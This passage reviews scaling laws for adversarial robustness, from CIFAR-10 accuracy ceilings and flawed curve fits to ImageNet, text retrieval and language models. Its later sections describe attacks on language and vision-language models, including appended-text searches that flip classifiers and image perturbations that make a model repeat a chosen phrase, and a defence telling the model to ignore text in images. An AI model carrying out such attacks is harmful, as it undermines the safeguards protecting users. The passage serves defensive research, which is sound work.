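| ViT-L/2 | 500 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 74.97 | 73.8 |

All four transformers beat the WideResNet figure by 0.4 to 1.3 points. WideResNets also beat it, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the transformers' advantage is about a point at most, and close to zero for the large transformer with short training. Near the top of the table, gaining a point takes roughly two and a half times the compute.

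Wu and colleagues stress that their best network beat the record WideResNet with fewer parameters, fewer distinct images and a worse image generator. It also used about one and a half times as much training compute, which they leave out of the comparison. At the reported speed of 3.18 training steps per second, the run took about 43 hours on a large group of Google's TPU v4 chips. But the network was trained on each synthetic image about eight times, so fresh images might have improved it further.

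The transformers seem to improve with longer training at about the same rate as WideResNets. Training ViT-B/2 three times as long added 1.2 points, while the formula gives 1.8 for a WideResNet with as many parameters and three times as many new images. Training ViT-L/2 five times as long added 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 under the formula. These four runs cover only two network sizes and one set of images, so they cannot determine the exponents, let alone a floor.

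Reusing the WideResNet conversions for transformers is risky for two reasons. ViT-B/2 scored 73.5 percent under PGD-40 after half the usual training, but only 71.31 percent under AutoAttack after full training, so the gap between the attacks is probably at least 2 points rather than 1. Real photographs also made little difference in the same series of tests. ViT-B/2 scored 73.6 percent with synthetic images only, 73.8 percent with a tenth real images and 73.5 percent with a fifth. If photographs make as little difference for WideResNets, something else explains why four of the five runs in the earlier table beat their predictions.

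### MeanSparse and the leaderboard

In the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, WideResNet-94-16 is still first with 73.71 percent, and WideResNet-82-8 is third with 71.59. A modified copy of the record network, which for a time had the highest AutoAttack score, is second. Wu and colleagues' transformers are not on the list.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) introduced the modification in *MeanSparse*. They leave a trained network's weights unchanged and run the training images through it once, recording the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel just before every activation function. They then insert an operator that replaces any feature close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. They argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them. The modification raised the record network's AutoAttack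 accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

The operator is flat around the mean, so the gradient there is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information about those features. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. To check that the gain was real, they tested a small ResNet-18 with the gradient-free Square Attack and with an attack of their own, meant to avoid changing the features the operator would reset. Their own attack lowered the accuracy of the network with the operator from 53.89 to 53.56 percent, still above the unmodified network's 51.56 percent.

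A stronger attack on the large network removed the whole gain. The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the flat operator with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With this change, AutoAttack's improved PGD reduced the modified record network's robust accuracy to 73.10 percent, below the unmodified network's 73.71 percent. It reduced a second modified network, based on the one by Peng and colleagues, from 72.08 to 68.94 percent, below the unmodified version's 71.07 percent.

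*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, still uses the old figure. It names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 at 75.28 percent, RobustBench's AutoAttack score before the correction.

### Random noise and filtering

Stalder and colleagues took a similar risk with a different method. In both training and testing, they add random noise to each image and then apply a bilateral filter, which smooths the image but keeps sharp edges, before passing it to the network. They theorize that noise and filtering stop different kinds of attack. A WideResNet-82-12 with both reached 74.32 percent under ordinary AutoAttack.

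Because the noise is different each time, a single gradient is an unreliable guide for the attacker. A version of AutoAttack designed for random defences averages gradients over many draws of the noise, and it reduced the score to 73.00 percent. That is below the record, but the network had half as many parameters as the record run's and trained on 30 percent as many images. Together these come to about 15 percent of the record run's training compute, though Stalder and colleagues put it at about 35 percent.

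The gain is 1.6 points over the 71.41 percent of a plain WideResNet-82-12 trained for as long. According to the fit, a plain WideResNet would need about three times the compute for the same gain. Stalder and colleagues tried an attack tailored to their method only on smaller networks, so the gain may still shrink under such an attack.

Stalder and colleagues' smaller networks appear to gain more, but part of that gain comes from weak baselines. Their plain WideResNet-28-10 scored 64.40 percent, while Wang and colleagues had reported 67.31 percent for the same network and training length. Stalder and colleagues could not explain the difference. With noise and filtering, their network scored 70.9 percent under the stronger attack, 6.5 points above their own baseline but only 3.6 above the published one.

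They suggest that the method helps large networks less either because accuracy is saturating near the estimated human limit of 90 percent or because large networks learn something like the filter by themselves. An accuracy of 73 percent seems too far below 90 for saturation to be the reason. The curve flattens as compute grows, but it would also flatten if the ceiling were 80 or 100 percent.

### Two years without a higher verified score

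Bartoldson and colleagues published their record in 2024, and no network in the April 2026 table has a higher score once stronger attacks are counted. The fit predicts such a stall if nobody uses much more compute. For a WideResNet, scoring one point above the record would take about 2.5 times the record run's compute, and two points nearly 7 times. The largest transformer run used only 1.5 times the record run's compute.

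The stall is also partly due to a lack of new entries. Bunzel counted 98 networks in the CIFAR-10 list for this attack limit, and none dates from after 2024. The transformers would lead the list at 74.97 percent, but they are not on it. Because few people update the list, it cannot show that accuracy has stopped rising. A halt at 74 percent would also contradict the fit, which puts the ceiling for existing images at least 4 points higher.

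## How uncertain the extrapolation is

### Distance from the data

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to a grid of runs that used between about 2 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, a range of about three orders of magnitude. Their record run used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, and they estimate that human-level accuracy would take 10^30. The forecast therefore extends nearly ten orders of magnitude past the grid, and actual runs have tested less than one of those. At 10^30 FLOPs, the compute-optimal network would have about 9,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the grid, and its dataset would have 450,000 times as many images as the largest dataset there.

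An extrapolation this long assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Caballero and colleagues found a case where it didn't when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall more steeply at about 415 training examples, and their formula predicted the errors at larger sizes accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they fitted noise-free data generated from the curve, to imitate averaging over unlimited runs, they still needed points from 415 examples upwards. Nothing in the robustness runs suggests a break like this, but runs of up to 10^21 FLOPs can't rule one out at 10^24.

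### A fault in the Chinchilla fit

Bartoldson and colleagues took their fitting method from the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, where it went wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish a table of their losses, so Epoch AI's researchers, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 runs from the vector graphics of a figure. They read each run's loss from the colour of its dot, which is accurate to about 0.01. Five of the runs had very little data for their model size, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute. The researchers left these out and refitted the formula to the other 240.

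They measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping: they drew 240 runs at random from the original 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the fitted values gives a standard error for each constant. The best network size grows as the compute budget raised to the power β/(α+β), which the next table lists as the allocation exponent.

| Fit to the language-model runs | Runs | Allocation exponent | Floor E |
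|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400 | 0.454 | 1.69 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, five runs left out | 240 | 0.513 ± 0.02 | 1.82 ± 0.03 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, all runs | 245 | 0.512 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |

The exponent β also changed, from 0.285 to 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent, but the re-fit's 80 percent interval is about 50 times as wide. Obtaining an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 training runs.

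According to one of Chinchilla's lead authors, the optimiser stopped too early because the team had averaged the Huber errors over the runs instead of adding them up. With a threshold of 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 1 percent contributes only about 0.00001 to the total, and averaging over hundreds of runs makes the loss hundreds of times smaller still. The improvements were then small enough to meet the optimiser's convergence criterion before the fit had converged. This happened in every bootstrap sample, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the intervals came out far too narrow.

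The re-fit was open to doubt because points read from a figure could be slightly wrong. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, removed most of that doubt. Their software recovered 115 Chinchilla runs by decoding the coordinates stored in a figure file. Bootstrapping these runs gave an allocation exponent of about 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported width of 0.001. They reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the finished fit instead of fitting afresh. They give no interval for E.

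For robustness, an error of this size in the allocation exponent would hardly matter. An interval 0.05 wide would make the best network size at 10^30 FLOPs uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, and a network twice or half the best size needs only slightly more compute. The exponents from Approaches 1 and 2 of Bartoldson and colleagues, 0.56 and 0.48, differ by more than that. Over nine powers of ten in compute, this difference changes the network size by a factor of five. By the trade-off formula, an error that large would require about 60 percent more compute.

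The estimate of the floor is much less certain. The re-fit raised Chinchilla's E by 7 percent, about four standard errors. Restoring five of the 245 runs raised it by another 4 percent but left the allocation exponent unchanged. If the robustness floor of 0.48 were also 7 percent too low, the true floor would be 0.515 and the ceiling would be 87.1 percent instead of 89.8.

The standard errors give another rough estimate of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's standard error for E is 1.7 percent with 240 runs, while Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their five main constants to 28. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, 28 runs would give an error of about 5 percent. That is 0.027 on the DG floor of 0.56, or 2 points of robust accuracy. This estimate is too high if the robustness runs are less noisy than the language-model runs, which they may well be.

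### Signs of early stopping in the robustness fit

Bartoldson and colleagues do not say whether they summed or averaged the errors, but their published constants allow a partial check. For Approach 3 they ran the optimiser from 648 combinations of starting values. B started at 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 and ended at 7,000.0, A started at 5, 6 or 7 and ended at 6.0, and κ started at 0.6 or 0.8 and ended at 0.6. Three of the eight constants thus ended at one of their starting values, as they would if the optimiser had stopped early. B may instead have stayed at 7,000 because changing it by one unit has so little effect on the loss that the optimiser has almost no slope to follow.

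Either way, the data probably did not determine B. At an FID of 0 the data term is (7,000/D)^β, so with B stuck at 7,000, β alone sets both the height and the steepness of the curve. Any error in the 7,000 then shifts the other fitted constants, including the floor of 0.52.

Approach 2 is harder to judge. Its constants moved, but they ended close to one of its 3,125 starting points. That point has A and B at 7.4 and α and β at 0.25, and the final values are 6.69, 9.89, 0.24 and 0.23. The nearest starting values for E were 0.37 and 0.61. The starting point may have been a good guess, since it already predicts losses near the measured ones. But it also implies an even split between network and data, so the agreement with Chinchilla's even split is weaker evidence than it seems. Approach 1, which has no starting values of this kind, gives an uneven split.

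### How errors in the inputs affect the constants

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the allocation advice holds despite errors in the data. It found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla study differ from those given by a standard formula by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. Refitting with three versions of the counts did not meaningfully change the five constants, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

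They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number leaves the exponents unchanged, because A absorbs the factor. Adding the same number to every count does change the exponents. It alters small networks by a larger proportion than big ones, which bends the curve, so a single exponent has to fit a slope that varies with network size. They added or removed up to 40 million parameters, when the smallest network had 42 million. Across that range, α went from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897. If β stayed near 0.37, the allocation exponent would have gone from about 0.65 to 0.43.

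Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the allocation advice withstands sizable errors, and they call the rise in E gentle. It is gentle for choosing a network size, but a 21 percent rise in the robustness floor would lower the accuracy ceiling by 7.6 points. Although their largest distortions are extreme, anything that affects small networks differently from large ones acts in the same way, and the small WideResNets did have higher losses than the formula predicted.

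### Near-equal fits

Even a perfect optimiser may leave the forecast uncertain, because very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this a Rashomon effect and measured it on four published sets of language-model runs, with 81 to 149 runs each. They fitted the three-term formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When the fits were extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most and least optimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute they predicted for a given loss.

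Part of this uncertainty comes from poor optimisation. Starting from 3,125 points, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used, the standard method gave fitting errors 2 to 180 percent above the smallest possible. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 points did better than one of 3,125.

To find the smallest possible error, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every prediction for the measured runs. The lowest and highest corners of a box of possible constants then give the lowest and highest predictions for that box. The algorithm discards a box if even its best case fits the runs worse than a fit already found. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and repeats. It stops when no remaining box could contain a noticeably better fit. The method is too slow to map every near-equal fit of the five-constant formula, so the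 factors of 14 to 146 come from a local search, and the true factors can only be larger.

The ambiguity remains even when the optimisation is nearly perfect. In a synthetic example, a power law plus a floor was fitted to ten losses generated between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs with 2 percent noise. At 300 times the measured range, the compute estimates from two fits differed by a factor of 75, although their errors differed by less than 0.12 percent. Fits with errors within 1 percent of the lowest gave predicted losses between 0.12 and 0.24 at that scale.

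The curve behind the data had no floor. It was a power law whose exponent dropped from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through, and continuing it to the same point gives a loss of about 0.045. Every near-best fit therefore predicted a loss at least 2.6 times too high, presumably because the formula could only represent the slowdown as the approach to a floor. Forecasts of robust accuracy could be too pessimistic for the same reason, since the shrinking gains over the measured range could reflect either a floor of 0.48 or a power law that becomes shallower without reaching a floor.

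The robustness forecast is more exposed to extrapolation error than the language-model forecasts. It is fitted to 28 runs, while each of the others has at least 81, and it extends to about four billion times the compute of its largest grid run, compared with 300 times for the others. One of the four language-model datasets, from the Delphi project, also includes seven larger runs, held out to test the extrapolation at up to 300 times the fitted compute. The record WideResNet used only about 6 times the compute of the largest run in the robustness grid.

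### Which curve shapes extrapolate best

Caballero and colleagues compared five formulas on a benchmark of vision and language results, fitting each to the smaller runs and using it to predict the larger ones. The next table shows the share of tasks on which each formula was most accurate.

| Formula | Vision (percent of tasks) | Language (percent of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 3 | 10 |
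| Power law plus a floor | 4 | 5 |
| The same, with a shift that allows a slow start | 10 | 10 |
| Curve between random guessing and a floor | 14 | 0 |
| Broken power law plus a floor | 69 | 75 |

The robustness formula uses a power law plus a floor for each of its inputs, and that form rarely ranked first in the comparison. The comparison favours the broken power law, which the same paper proposes and which has more constants to adjust. The scores also vary a lot by type of task, and the results for language-model loss are the most relevant to a forecast of loss. Across five language models, adding a floor to the power law reduced its error on the larger runs from 0.6–1.7 percent to 0.03–0.17 percent. The broken power law was only slightly more accurate than the version with a floor, and it was less accurate on the smallest model.

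The vision results were error rates on new classification tasks after pretraining. On 57 of the 72 tasks, the power laws with and without a floor had identical extrapolation errors, which suggests that the fit set the floor to zero. On ImageNet, those errors were mostly between 4 and 14 percent, while the broken power law's were about 1 percent or less. A fit can therefore set the floor to zero, match the smaller runs, and still predict the larger ones badly.

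### Why the floor is hard to see from above

When every measurement lies well above the floor, a steeper curve with a higher floor looks almost the same as a shallower curve with a lower floor. To see how close the match is for DG images, suppose the lowest loss at each compute budget follows Approach 2's fitted curve, with a floor of 0.561, between 2.5 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs. For any other floor, one can choose a power law that agrees with this curve at both ends of the range and measure how far apart the two are in between.

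| Assumed floor | Exponent | Largest gap in loss within the range | Accuracy at 10^21 FLOPs | Accuracy at 10^30 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 74.1 | over 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.094 | 0.004 | 73.5 | 86.2 |
| 0.561 | 0.117 | 0 | 73.3 | 82.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.141 | 0.004 | 73.1 | 80.4 |

Floors of 0.50 and 0.60 give curves that differ from the original by at most 0.004, and shifting the curves slightly to spread the error halves that to about 0.002. This is close to the spread between Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, which is equivalent to about 0.0016 in loss. A pure power law is easier to rule out because it differs from the original by 0.014. At 10^21 FLOPs, close to the record run, the two curves with different floors differ by only 0.4 points of accuracy, but at 10^30 they differ by nearly 6.

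Averaging over many runs could separate these floors, but only if nothing else bends the curve by 0.002. Several things might, such as the change of learning rate and batch size at 10 million images. The real fit is also less constrained than this example, because it has to separate the effects of network size and dataset size, which vary only about 50-fold and 20-fold, less than compute does. Among the runs kept in the fit, only those of the four largest networks, with 122 to 316 million parameters, go beyond 10 million images.

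### Compute needed for 87 percent

A small error in the floor becomes a huge error in compute for any target near the ceiling. Take 87 percent robust accuracy with perfect images (an FID of 0). The straight line requires a loss of (1.2575 − 0.87) / 0.7496 = 0.517. If R is the reducible loss at 10^21 FLOPs and p is the exponent with which it shrinks, the compute for a loss L is

$$\text{FLOPs} = 10^{21}\left(\frac{R}{L-E}\right)^{1/p}$$

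With Approach 2's constants, R is 0.160, p is 0.1174 and E is 0.48. The target is 0.037 above the floor, so the reducible loss must shrink by a factor of 4.33. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of about 260,000 (4.33 raised to the power 1/0.1174), to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOPs.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other published fits and for easier targets, using each fit's own constants.

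| Fit | Floor E | 80 percent | 85 percent | 87 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2, as used for the forecast | 0.48 | 6 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Approach 2, no runs dropped | 0.49 | 8 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Approach 3 | 0.52 | 5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^27 | never |

The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach 80 percent robustness agree to within a factor of nine. For 85 percent, Approach 3's estimate is more than 2,000 times that of Approach 2. For 87 percent, restoring the 12 dropped runs raises the estimate eightfold, from about a quarter to about twice the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. Approach 3 never reaches 87 percent because its ceiling is 86.8 percent.

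Rounding alone can change the forecast compute by a factor of ten. Bartoldson and colleagues give the floor E to two digits, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.485. With the other constants unchanged, reaching 87 percent takes 9 × 10^25 FLOPs at the lower value and 9 × 10^26 at the higher. Near E = 0.48, each change of 0.001 in E changes the compute by about a quarter, and 0.001 is less than the noise in a single run. An estimate like 10^30 FLOPs is therefore not accurate even to the nearest power of ten. In all the fits, however, compute grows extremely fast over the last few points below the ceiling, wherever that ceiling is.

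### What the fit holds fixed

All of these calculations assume that only the network size, the number of images and the image quality change between small runs and large ones. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the network family, the attack, the loss and most other training settings the same in every run. Training with 20 attack steps instead of 10 would take 47 forward passes per image instead of 27, or 1.7 times the compute. Raising the floor by 0.002 or 0.003 increases the compute needed for the 87 percent target by about the same factor. Stronger attacks could also lower the floor itself, but the grid has no runs that test this.

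The learning rate and batch size do change, following a rule that lowers the learning rate as datasets grow, to 0.1 at 300 million images. The run at 10^30 FLOPs needs 45 trillion images, and no experiment has established what learning rate to use at that size. If the rule becomes less suitable as datasets grow, losses at the large end of the grid will be higher than they need to be, and the fitted floor will include the excess. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that other researchers have traced disagreements between language-model scaling laws to scale-dependent tuning and to differences in how compute and parameters were counted.

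Bartoldson and colleagues report no intervals for their constants or for the ceiling. Bootstrapping their existing runs would give intervals without new training, provided the optimiser converged each time. These intervals would cover only the noise among WideResNets that one team trained with one recipe. They would leave out the difference between teams, which was 3.7 points when Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published recipe. They would also leave out the difference between network families, where transformers have so far scored up to about a point higher for the same compute.

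## Fits on other data and other kinds of model

The CIFAR-10 ceiling comes from one dataset, one attack limit and one family of networks. If it reflected something general about robustness, curves should level off elsewhere. Studies have measured how robustness changes with scale on larger photographs, in text search and in language models, but only the text-search study fits a curve with a floor. None of them directly contradicts the CIFAR-10 ceiling, because each changes the data, the attack or the quantity that grows.

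### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers adversarially on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and on larger collections of up to about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. To save compute, they trained first on shrunken images with an attack of one or two steps, then much more briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

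The next table lists five of their eight scaling runs, leaving out three that another run beat with about the same compute or less. The last column shows the gain over the row above per tenfold increase in compute.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen in first stage | Relative compute | PGD-20 accuracy | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 1 | 52.5 | |
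| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 3.4 | 56.1 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 6.8 | 58.3 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 18 | 62.2 | 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 77 | 68.2 | 9 |

The gains show no sign of shrinking, and Wang, Li and colleagues report no saturation point. In the CIFAR-10 formula, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a quarter less than the one before. For DG images, a similar 77-fold increase adds 6 to 8 points, depending on how the two studies' compute counts are matched, compared with nearly 16 points on ImageNet.

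This is weak evidence against a ceiling. The source of the images changes in most rows, so part of the gain may come from more varied data. A curve can also rise steadily over a wide range before it levels off, and these runs cover less than two orders of magnitude.

The runs are more informative about the formula's structure. On ImageNet alone, replacing ViT-L/16 with the larger ViT-H/14 took 3.4 times the compute and added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and three times as many images seen, the same replacement added 2.2 points. In Approach 2, a larger network lowers the loss by the same amount regardless of the data, but these results suggest that a shortage of data limits the gain. The comparison is rough because the ViT-H/14 runs also used stronger attacks, and one of them used smaller images.

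Their best network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters and reached 71.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best reached 59.6 percent and used a twelfth of the compute. ViT-g/14 has 83.9 percent clean accuracy, the same as ViT-H/14, so its accuracy under AutoAttack can rise by at most 13 points unless its clean accuracy also rises.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more synthetic images and larger networks on ImageNet and reached 71.54 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. As they scaled up, the training loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted, so they had to change the training to counter these problems. Neither team fitted a formula, so there is no ImageNet floor to compare with the CIFAR-10 floor.

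### Image models without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fitted formulas to 36 existing image models that had been trained in the ordinary way. The models have 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks changed the photographs visibly, without limiting the size of the change or using the models' gradients. They included random colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, noise, blur, and versions of the same objects in other artistic styles.

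Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. With N for parameters and D for training images, their two fits are

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N, \qquad \text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

The attack success rate is 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in images. Zimmerli and colleagues describe the gains from data as saturating, but a logarithmic fit does not approach a limit. The fit for parameters reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the largest model in the sample, and gives negative rates beyond that.

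Larger models also tend to train on more images, so a fit on either variable alone includes some of the other's effect. A fit on both gives 12.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters and only 0.5 per tenfold increase in images. Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate the effects by rotating the two variables with principal component analysis before fitting. If they kept both components, the rotation gives the same answer as an ordinary fit and doesn't separate the effects.

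Individual models also lie far from the line. The line gives a rate of 20 percent for DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters, but the measured rate was 10.3 percent, the best of all 36 models. DINOv2-G was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, while two models that nearly matched it were trained on about 155 times as many.

These fits differ from the CIFAR-10 forecast but are not evidence for or against it, because an ordinary network can withstand a patterned overlay and still fail on every image under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Their human test also came out differently from the one on CIFAR-10. Six people classified photographs under one of the hardest patterns and averaged more than 93 percent accuracy at every strength. At the highest strength, even the best models got wrong about 13 percent of the images that people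 got right.

### Text search

In dense retrieval, a neural network turns a search query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the query's. For *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such networks with 0.5 to 82 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and passages. They attacked the networks by replacing important words in a low-ranked document with synonyms to move it up the ranking.

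For networks with ordinary training, the loss under attack fluctuated too much to fit. After adversarial training it followed a power law plus a floor:

$$L = \left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu} + \delta$$

Here N is the number of parameters, and M, μ and δ are fitted constants. A second fit has the same form with dataset size in place of N.

| What grows | Exponent | Floor δ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 1.14 | 0.22 | 0.908 |
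| Dataset size | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.995 |

Each fit has the same form as one term of the CIFAR-10 formula plus its floor, but the exponents are much larger. Halving the reducible loss takes 1.8 times the parameters or 2.4 times the data, compared with 18 and 20 times on CIFAR-10. The largest network's predicted loss is only 0.004 above the floor, so the curve has flattened within the measured range. The best fitted CIFAR-10 run is about 0.17 above its floor.

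This is the clearest case outside CIFAR-10 of robustness levelling off along a smooth curve, but the floor's value is doubtful. Each fit varies either dataset size or network size and holds the other fixed, so its floor includes the loss caused by limiting the fixed one. The fits also disagree for the largest network on the full training set, where the first gives a loss of 0.22 and the second about 0.09. They can't both be right unless the experiments differed in some other way.

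Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula with both variables and one floor. Its robustness measure averages results under the attack with results on unfamiliar kinds of text, and its floor is only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the training method. They attribute the floors to wrong or missing labels in the data, which would limit any model even without an attack. They did not convert the loss into a share of correct answers, so the study doesn't give a ceiling to compare with 90 percent.

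### Language models and the attacker's compute

Without adversarial training, the effect of size on language models' robustness is just as irregular. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues built text classifiers from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the classifiers with an automated search for a short piece of text that changes the classifier's answer when added to the input. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20 percent of the time. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

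The attacker's compute had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues describe it with a straight line in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are constants for each model. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. Using 100 times the compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to 53 percent.

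This curve levels off at 100 percent attack success. On CIFAR-10, where the size of the change to the image is limited, the attacker gains little from computation beyond PGD-40. A language model's robust accuracy means little without a statement of how much computation the attacker used, and any ceiling on that accuracy would depend on the amount.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more training texts and trained on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round takes more.

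For each model size, Howe and colleagues then plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate on one input against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, every line had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the compute the attacker needs by only 41 percent, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than they needed. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually win if this trend continues. That is also an extrapolation, and no one has yet run experiments at the sizes where defence would win.

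Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their spam-detection runs on eight models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The defence compute needed to reduce attack success to 10 percent grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters and the exponent has a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The number of training texts needed shrinks as N^−0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times the compute and 38 percent of the texts. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, so defence compute falls from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

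The exponent may be too low because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which probably inflated the small models' compute. The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, but the interval for their exponent, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be much use.

All 16 runs reached the target, so no ceiling appeared below 90 percent on this task and against this attack. But a power law for the compute needed to reach a target can't represent a ceiling, because it assumes that every model can reach the target. Canale also looked at models that Howe and colleagues had trained against a weaker attack that tries random text. None reached the target at any size, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15 and 35 percent. Changing the training attack moved the best result by more than the range in dispute for the CIFAR-10 ceiling, where every run used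 the same ten-step attack.

### Compute spent at inference

The 2024 formulas have no separate term for compute used at inference, when the trained model is run, because a WideResNet classifies each image in a single pass. Reasoning models can use more compute at inference by writing out a longer chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning brought the success rate of many text attacks close to zero. It helped far less on attacked images, where the success rate against o1-v, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell only from 46 to 39 percent at the highest reasoning effort they reported.

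*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, including Bartoldson, 2025) offers an explanation, hypothesizing that inference compute adds more robustness the more closely the attacked input resembles the training data. The paper tests this on three models that answer questions about images and had different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker altered an image to make the model repeat a chosen phrase, and the defender could add an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps; a higher loss means the model resisted better.

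| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Throughout training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already the most robust. Each figure is an average of just two runs, but a second experiment had a similar result. Longer reasoning added little robustness to InternVL 3.5, an open model with a 20-billion-parameter language component. After McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images, the same increase in reasoning added much more.

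They fitted no formula, so there is no exponent or floor, but of the results here, this one has the most potential to change the CIFAR-10 ceiling. If training and inference compute reinforce each other, a ceiling fitted to networks that make one pass per image would not hold for a system that uses more compute on each image. Nobody has tested this on CIFAR-10 with the usual attack limit.

Extra reasoning may help least with images that no longer show the original object. When McDonald and colleagues attacked their most robust model to make it call a football a cube, the attack worked by making the ball in the picture look like a cube. With the security instruction, the attack needed many more steps, and the cube looked more convincing.
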